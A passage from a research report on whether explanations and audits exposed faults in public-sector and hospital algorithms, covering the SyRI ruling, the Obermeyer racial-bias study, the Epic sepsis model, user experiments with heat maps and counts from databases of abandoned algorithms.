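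Idaho only just counts as a case in which the model changed. The department kept the formula, but the settlement lets each person keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, whatever the formula now produces. People who joined the programme later presumably have no earlier budget to fall back on. The dispute over the manual is unusually clear evidence that a duty to explain can rule out a model before it is used, because the state lost its chosen replacement when the publisher would not open it to the people being assessed.

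### SyRI's secret risk model

Dutch officials devised SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, in 2014. It linked data from different government bodies to find people who resembled those already caught committing fraud. Four local authorities used it to list people suspected of housing or social security fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

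Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, sued the state over the law that authorised SyRI, so they did not have to prove that the system had flagged the wrong people. The government refused to disclose how SyRI inferred a risk of fraud from personal data (Human Rights Watch, 2020), and the court was not persuaded that the government needed to keep the risk model secret. The two sides disagreed about how sophisticated SyRI was, and the court could not check who was right.

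On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court weighed the benefit of catching fraud against the intrusion into privacy, and found the law too hard to understand and verify to justify that intrusion. It was also concerned about how much data the system could use. The ruling did not ban all risk models, so the government could have tried again with a better law.

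The government did not appeal. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

SyRI is another model that was stopped, but no explanation revealed a fault in it. The court would have had the same difficulty verifying SyRI whether it was accurate or badly wrong. The companies that withheld explanations under European data protection law generally kept their models. The Dutch state was in a weaker position because it had to justify intruding on people's privacy, which it could not do while hiding how the system worked.

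### Formulas, explanation tools and complex models

| | Arkansas | Idaho | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected first | People whose care hours fell | People whose budgets fell | Organisations concerned about privacy and rights |
| When the workings came out | During the litigation | Weeks after the 2012 lawsuit began | Not before the ruling |
| What disclosure added | Two coding mistakes | Proof of poor data and missing checks | Nothing, as there was none |
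| What decided the outcome | Inadequate public notice | Inadequate notices, then an unreliable formula | Secrecy and weak privacy safeguards |

In the two US cases, people inspected the system itself and the records of how the state had built it. A post hoc explanation tool would have given them much less. In Idaho, it could have accurately shown K.C. how much age had lowered the budget, but not that this amount came from a fifth of the original records. In Arkansas, a tool might have been more useful. If it had shown that cerebral palsy made almost no difference to the hours of someone severely disabled by it, a nurse or lawyer would have had good reason to suspect the software.

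Both US systems were also simple enough for an expert to read, so they may be a poor guide to models with thousands or millions of weights. Eppink argues that if this many problems could go unnoticed in a basic spreadsheet, complex systems need even closer oversight. That is a good argument for oversight, but it doesn't show that reading a complex model would reveal its problems.

How far these cases apply to neural networks depends on the type of fault. Idaho's worst problems were in the data and the lack of testing. An expert could look for missing records, an underrepresented region or a skipped annual check behind a neural network too, without understanding its weights. Mistakes like those in Arkansas would be harder to recognise. Experts could spot them there by comparing the software with the method it was supposed to follow. A neural network that has learned its own rules from data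 has no such specification, so a reader who finds an odd rule must decide whether it is an error or a real pattern, as the doctors did with asthma.

SyRI's problem was secrecy, which the government could have fixed by disclosing the model if it was simple. With a large neural network, the court might have been unable to verify how the model worked even if the government had disclosed every weight.

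## Two hospital algorithms whose faults were found by checking outcomes

In Arkansas and Idaho, lawyers and experts found faults by reading each state's software and the records behind it. For two algorithms that many US hospitals use, researchers instead compared the scores with how ill the patients actually were. One algorithm chose patients for extra care, and the other warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

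### Choosing patients for extra care

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients expected to benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these products.

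The researchers used a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score understated Black patients' needs relative to white patients'. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

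To measure the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors could have corrected the tool's selections but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

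### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The tool was faulty because its manufacturer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients need the most help. The tool did not use race as an input, but Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty reaching a clinic, mistrust of doctors and discrimination.

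An invented example shows how this makes an accurate model unfair. A hospital has two places for four patients. It spends $3,000 per condition on patients in group A but only $2,000 on patients in group B, who get less treatment.

| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Next year's cost | Chosen by predicted cost | Chosen by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | $15,000 | Yes | Yes |
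| 2 | A | 4 | $12,000 | Yes | No |
| 3 | B | 5 | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| 4 | B | 3 | $6,000 | No | No |

A model that predicts every cost to the dollar gives both places to group A, although patient 3 is sicker than patient 2. Improving the model's accuracy can't fix this, because its predictions are already perfect.

Statisticians call a score R calibrated across two groups, for some outcome Y, if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both:

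$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,\ \text{Black}]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,\ \text{white}]$$

The real tool roughly met this condition when Y was cost, and failed it when Y was illness.

| Average outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An outcome audit would therefore have cleared the tool if the auditors had measured it against the manufacturer's own target.

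### Why the inputs would have looked reasonable

The tool's inputs included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. Suppose a hospital had calculated Shapley values for a high-scoring patient and found that the main factors were last year's spending, heart failure and a long list of prescriptions. A doctor would probably have approved, since all three are common in very sick people and none is as odd as the rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The values would also have been correct, because the tool predicted cost and they would have shown how much each input contributed to that prediction.

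A suspicious reader might have asked why past spending mattered so much to a tool meant to measure need. A description of the tool's target is a more direct way to answer that question, and the target was publicly known. A 2016 Society of Actuaries evaluation had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients with the same needs.

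To confirm that the prediction target caused the fault, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race as an input that differed only in what they predicted.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
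| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. This group accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness than the group selected by predicted cost.

### The repair and the company's defence

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer together changed the algorithm to predict an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a future version.

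New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's owner, UnitedHealth Group, on 25 October 2019. They told it to stop using the product, Impact Pro, unless it could show the software was free of racial bias, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the complaint was that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

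The case counts as a model that was changed after an outcome audit revealed its fault. However, the published repair was a trial, so someone who wants proof that hospitals received a corrected product would put the case under "no visible effect".

### The Epic sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. In its own documents, Epic put the model's accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale used for the credit and pneumonia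 models.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that claim in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model scored 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, yet raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine about eight of them to find one case. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, and those are the patients an alert could have helped most.

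Epic replied that the hospital had not tuned the model and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have improved the score of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

### Predicting what doctors already suspected

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis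 was not the one that matters to patients.

The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score jumps at 2:15. A test that covers the whole stay may count this as a correct prediction, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

A later study of 77,000 patients measured the effect of this timing, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model scored 0.87 when the researchers included every prediction from a patient's stay. It scored 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model's inputs partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

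A tool that predicts poorly can still be useful. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which the model's alerts led to faster treatment and shorter stays. But elsewhere the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

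### The 2022 overhaul

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. These changes closely match the criticisms.

The 2021 study can't have started the project, though, because Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the study came out. The study may still have influenced the final design. This is another case in which an outcome audit exposed a model's fault and the model was changed, but how much the audit contributed to the change is uncertain. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model and 95 were using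 the new one, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### Evaluations of the revised model

Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the new version beat the old one at all four health systems they studied. Two other evaluations also appeared in 2026: *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues).

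| Study | Hospital visits | Trained on local patients | Accuracy per visit | Accuracy per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The last two columns differ because the model scores each patient many times. To measure accuracy per visit, Tuttle and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. Ward staff don't know in advance which eight hours those will be. When the team instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, accuracy fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lack of local training may explain part of the difference from the other studies.

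The timing problem seems much smaller in the new version. At the four health systems, accuracy was still 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients at the four health systems had sepsis. None of these evaluations tested whether the new model saves lives.

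### What reading the models added

The published diagnoses of the two faults did not depend on reading a model's weights. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know what the care tool predicted, and Singh needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis. Both facts belong in a model's documentation, and a description of the target largely explained why each model failed. Without that description, Obermeyer and colleagues would have known that the care tool favoured white patients, but not that a different target would largely correct this.

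However, the documentation was not enough to expose either fault. The care tool's manufacturer considered cost a sensible target, and so did much of the industry. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs. An administrator could have asked why an early-warning tool used antibiotic orders, but antibiotics are also an obvious thing to check for in a patient with an infection. Somebody may have raised the problem privately. The validation that Wong, Otles and colleagues described as the first independent one came about three years after the model's release.

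In both cases, therefore, researchers found the fault by auditing outcomes. If describing the target counts as a form of inspection, then inspection was how they understood the fault, but not how they found it.

### Auditing a model before use

These cases are good evidence that outcome audits can find faults that explanations miss. But audits need outcome data, which often exist only after a model has harmed people. Obermeyer and colleagues could do their analysis because they had the algorithm's scores linked to diagnoses and laboratory results, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Epic's alerts had been running for years before the study criticizing them appeared. By contrast, the Pittsburgh researchers read the asthma rule before any hospital had used their models to send patients home.

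But hospitals can sometimes audit an algorithm before it harms anyone. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. both tested the new sepsis model in silent mode, in which it scored real patients but clinicians did not see the results. A hospital could also have tested the care tool on old records before using it to select patients.

Silent testing works well for sepsis because the outcome is usually known within days. A lender would have to wait much longer to learn which borrowers default. Silent testing would not have revealed the asthma problem, because patients with asthma would still have received intensive care during the test.

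## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a faulty model

People who read an explanation and miss a model's fault rarely leave a record of it, so court files and regulators' reports can't show how often this happens. Researchers can measure it by building a model with a known fault, showing some people an explanation and others only the predictions, and comparing how well each group detects the fault. The best-known experiments of this kind were published between 2018 and 2023, and trials from 2026 have mostly had similar results.

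### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are better at correcting a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In the study, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and one version also used six other facts.

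The formula did not account for how many bathrooms an apartment had relative to its bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the model's prediction by $700,000, leaving it well above a good estimate.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
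| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who saw the version with two facts were better than the others at guessing what it would predict, so they did understand it. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, a one-line warning removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation.

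The participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 each, and they used the formula to price apartments, not to check whether it was sound. A bank validator who read the same formula might well ask why it ignored the number of bedrooms. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who use a transparent model than about people who inspect one.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

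In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with an AI model's estimates. For three of the six, the estimates came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that these maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients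 over 80.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps almost certainly did not restore all the accuracy lost to the biased models, but they could have restored more than half of it.

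To benefit from a map, a clinician had to realise that a bright patch over a bone meant the model was responding to the patient's age. But AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, too few to make a pattern easy to notice. In a hospital they would see more patients and could order further tests, though they would have less time to study each map.

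### Suspecting a fault and not knowing to look

Two studies by overlapping teams tested whether people would reject a faulty model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at an imaginary company that sold software for recognising dog breeds. They looked at photographs, predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model.

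One model had learned to recognise the background instead of the dog. Most participants noticed that its heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some people still recommended the model, and its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map. Participants gave a lower median rating, 1 or 2, to a model trained on wrongly labelled images. They relied overwhelmingly on its visibly wrong predictions. The heat maps would have been little help, because maps from models trained with right and wrong labels looked much the same.

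The later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one group which misleading signals a model might have learned. Some people in each group saw heat maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly a model responds to a feature the user has named, such as a striped pattern. A control group saw only predictions.

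| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings on the same five-point scale. Without a warning, all three explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but none led them to reject it conclusively. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test did so.

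The warning matters because somebody who doesn't suspect stripes won't run a concept test for stripes. A heat map, likewise, can highlight only what is in the image. The researchers trained one model to treat a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray as a sign that the patient had not reached puberty. A reviewer who looked only at X-rays without the tag could not have seen it highlighted.

The heat maps could also have misled a reviewer who did suspect the tag, because they often highlighted it even when the model did not use it. Neither the heat maps nor the concept test worked reliably for a less visible signal, a blurred background.

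*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded, more hopefully, that some methods may be able to detect shortcuts nobody has thought of. It measured how far explanations of models with a planted shortcut differ from explanations of models without one. This shows that explanations can contain a usable signal, but a hospital or bank normally has one model to judge and no sound version to compare it with.

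### When explanation tools disagree

Reviewers who use more than one explanation tool may have to decide which to believe. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) examines how often different methods conflict and what data scientists do about it. Of those interviewed, 84% had met such conflicts in their daily work.

Some conflicts between explanations are harmless, like the one between the Shapley value and the counterfactual for the loan applicant's late payments. Others could determine whether a reviewer finds a fault. Suppose one tool gives income as the main reason for a refusal and another gives the applicant's postcode. A reviewer who trusts the first tool will approve the model, while one who trusts the second will ask whether the postcode is a proxy for race.

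The paper calls for measures that would help people identify the more reliable explanation. One such measure is the FinRegLab and Stanford method of changing the inputs a tool names. The better credit tools mostly agreed, so disagreement may partly reflect poor tools. A developer can also deliberately make an explanation misleading.

### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

The most convincing successes for post hoc explanation come from chest X-ray studies in which researchers who were already looking for a problem used heat maps to find out what their models had learned.

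Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems to test whether models trained at some hospitals would work at others. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana, on the 0.5-to-1 scale used for the credit and sepsis models. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH images.

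The team therefore suspected that the model was relying partly on recognising the hospital. To see whether a network could do this, the team trained a second one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps of this second network highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray.

The marker was a real discovery, but only part of the problem. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the marker would not have fixed the model. Mount Sinai's emergency department also stored its X-rays with inverted colours, a cue the networks could use, but the researchers noticed this only by looking through the images themselves.

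Explanations were more useful in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. Several published models for detecting COVID-19 had learned from positive X-rays collected in one place and negative ones collected in another, so any difference between the two collections, even in lettering, would separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. The researchers saw this risk at the start. They trained their own models the same way, and these scored above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere.

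The team then made heat maps to find out why. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, along with arrows, image edges and other areas that radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the letters between images. In one X-ray from a patient without COVID-19, adding the letters from a positive image raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

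In this case, testing at new hospitals revealed a fault, and the explanations helped identify it. DeGrave and colleagues add that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, if more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could gain accuracy at both by recognising a patient's sex. This is a good reason to use explanations even on a model that passes every outside test.

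The discovery may have had little effect on patients. Imaging Technology News reports that multiple hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the published models, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

Researchers can also confirm a suspected shortcut without an explanation tool. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model meant to detect the condition may learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested for this by excluding X-rays that showed drains, and the models' performance fell. Zech and colleagues had warned of the same shortcut four years earlier, so the later researchers knew what to remove.

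### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Explanations can appear to help simply because they persuade people to follow a model that is usually right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that most earlier studies reporting a benefit used AI much more accurate than the people it advised. Its own experiments used AI about as accurate as the participants. A survey of the field, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes such a result, in which explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the human-AI team's performance.

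*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which an AI combined several kinds of data and gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw what each kind of data suggested and an explanation in words. The added information raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%.

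The share of trials in which people respond correctly to the advice is

$$a f+(1-a)r$$

where a is the share of advice that is correct, f is how often people follow correct advice, and r is how often they override wrong advice. The first row of the table gives the experiment's results. The other rows apply the same f and r to less accurate models.

| Share of advice that is correct | Overall advice only | Fuller advice with explanation |
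|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The fuller version becomes harmful when less than about 47% of the advice is correct. Few hospitals would buy a model that inaccurate, but a model that is accurate overall can still be wrong most of the time about one group of patients. People might become more suspicious of a model after seeing it fail repeatedly.

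Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been right without the model resisted its wrong advice 92% of the time when the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. A citation points to outside evidence and does not explain how the model reached its answer. Answers with citations may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

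Reviews have found little extra benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it examined, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the additional gain was not statistically significant.

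*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heat maps, concluded that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations. Haag (2025) pooled experiments statistically in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* and also concluded that explanations were not the main reason people did better with AI support. The November 2026 experiment shows that people's average accuracy can rise even as they get worse at catching faults.

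### Conditions under which explanations helped

Having a specific fault to look for seems to matter most when people use explanations to check a model. The X-ray researchers knew that their images came from sources that differed in ways unrelated to disease, and the participants who rejected the faulty dog-breed model had been told what to look for. In a regulated industry, the suspicion of a specific fault could come from a complaint, an outcome audit or a list of faults found in similar models.

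It probably also helps if the reader is trained, though the evidence is weaker. DeGrave and colleagues understood both neural networks and X-rays, whereas most of the clinicians who saw biased models did not know that such bias was possible. But training alone is not enough. About half the people in the 2022 dog-breed study had trained a machine-learning model before, and without a warning the group still did not reject the faulty model they were shown.

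An explanation has to be faithful to the model, and people can't judge that by looking at the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that some heat-map methods ignore the upper layers of a neural network, so the maps would look much the same if a coding mistake reset those layers to random values. Swapping the letters on the X-rays was a good check because it tested the model directly.

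Finally, people need time to act on what they see. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review also found that some clinicians relied too heavily on AI, particularly under time pressure or when an explanation was very reassuring. A doctor treating a patient in respiratory failure usually doesn't have time to question a heat map and alter the image to check it, the way a developer can when testing a model before release.

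## How often explanations changed a decision, counted across the cases

Experiments can test whether an explanation helps people notice a fault, but not how often institutions act on one. Two research teams have collected cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm or came under pressure to do so. Neither set out to measure the effect of explanations, but each collected more cases than the earlier sections cover.

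### Two collections of abandoned algorithms

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 cases in which organisations in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, nearly all of them public bodies, paused, cancelled or banned an automated system. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020. In 31 cases the system was already in use, in nine it had reached a pilot and in three it was still in development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition.

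The team recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
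| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

These add up to 147 factors, or about 2.4 per system, so the shares overlap. The team relied on published material for most systems and warns that it is hard to tell how much a factor such as media coverage affected a decision.

Doubts about whether a system worked often came from checking its results. A tool meant to predict gun and knife crime in England was supposedly up to 75% accurate, but West Midlands Police found it was right 14% to 19% of the time in its own area. Sweden switched off a system that policed unemployment benefits after a review found that 10% to 15% of its decisions were wrong.

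Johnson and colleagues, whose account of the Arkansas case appeared earlier, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms. In 24 of them (60%), the algorithm was abandoned. That figure isn't a success rate for campaigns in general, because the researchers chose cases partly for variety and good documentation.

Many of the campaigns began when the public discovered that an algorithm was in use, sometimes after months or years. Others began when people noticed harm. Critics then tried to diagnose the problem by testing the algorithm's outputs or by investigating the human decisions behind it. Johnson and colleagues found large audits of outputs highly effective. One such audit, Gender Shades, measured the errors of commercial facial recognition by race and gender, and many organisations cited it when they suspended their use or sale of the technology. In Pittsburgh, students learned through a public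 records request that the city had introduced predictive policing without properly consulting the neighbourhoods it affected. An investigation of this second kind can discredit a system without anyone learning how the model works.

Most of the organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and relatively few published their reasons. The classifications can also be wrong or out of date. The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, which contains the team's data as of December 2023, lists Idaho's budget formula as abandoned in 2016, although the state was still using it in March 2025.

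At least seven systems, including SyRI, appear in both collections, so together they contain fewer than 101 different cases.

### Explanations in the two collections

Neither team counted explanation tools as a cause of abandonment, but their case summaries allow a rough count of the cases in which examining how a system worked exposed a fault, or in which its secrecy was held against it. The coding in the next table is this report's own, and another reader could reasonably classify several cases differently.

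| | 61 paused or cancelled systems | 24 abandoned algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who examined the workings found a fault | 2 to 6 (3% to 10%) | 3 to 5 (13% to 21%) |
| Secrecy or missing reasons counted against the system | 6 (10%) | 2 (8%) |
| A post hoc explanation exposed a fault | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The two clearest examples of inspection in the first collection are a Los Angeles policing programme and a Danish tax collection system. The police department's inspector general found that the Los Angeles programme used inconsistent criteria, and an official review found serious technical flaws in the Danish system. Four other cases are less certain. For instance, the West Midlands crime tool contained a coding flaw, but it is unclear from the summary whether someone found it by reading the code or by investigating the poor test results.

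Secrecy was usually one objection among several. Los Angeles County dropped a child-abuse risk score that had a 95% false positive rate and did not show how each variable affected the result. North Tyneside Council in England stopped using a tool for checking benefit claims because it often labelled low-risk claims as high-risk and gave no reason. Both systems might have stayed in use despite their secrecy if they had been accurate. Secrecy mattered more in Houston, where teachers sued over a rating system that the school district could use to dismiss them. A judge allowed their claim that they could not properly check its results.

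The second collection has an unusually good example of people inspecting an algorithm before it was used. Missouri published its plan for a new algorithm to decide who qualified for care at home, and invited comments. Outside researchers found logical errors in it. They also worked with legal aid groups and home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate the algorithm's effect. The results showed that many people would lose care, and the state dropped the plan within a year. Because the researchers had both read the algorithm and tested its outputs, the state's decision can't be attributed to inspection alone.

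### What zero cases in 61 would mean

Suppose that post hoc explanations really had played no part in any of the 61 decisions. The true share of such decisions could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare events. The usual upper limit is the share p at which a random sample of 61 would have only a 5% chance of containing no examples:

$$(1-p)^{61}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/61}\approx 4.8\%$$

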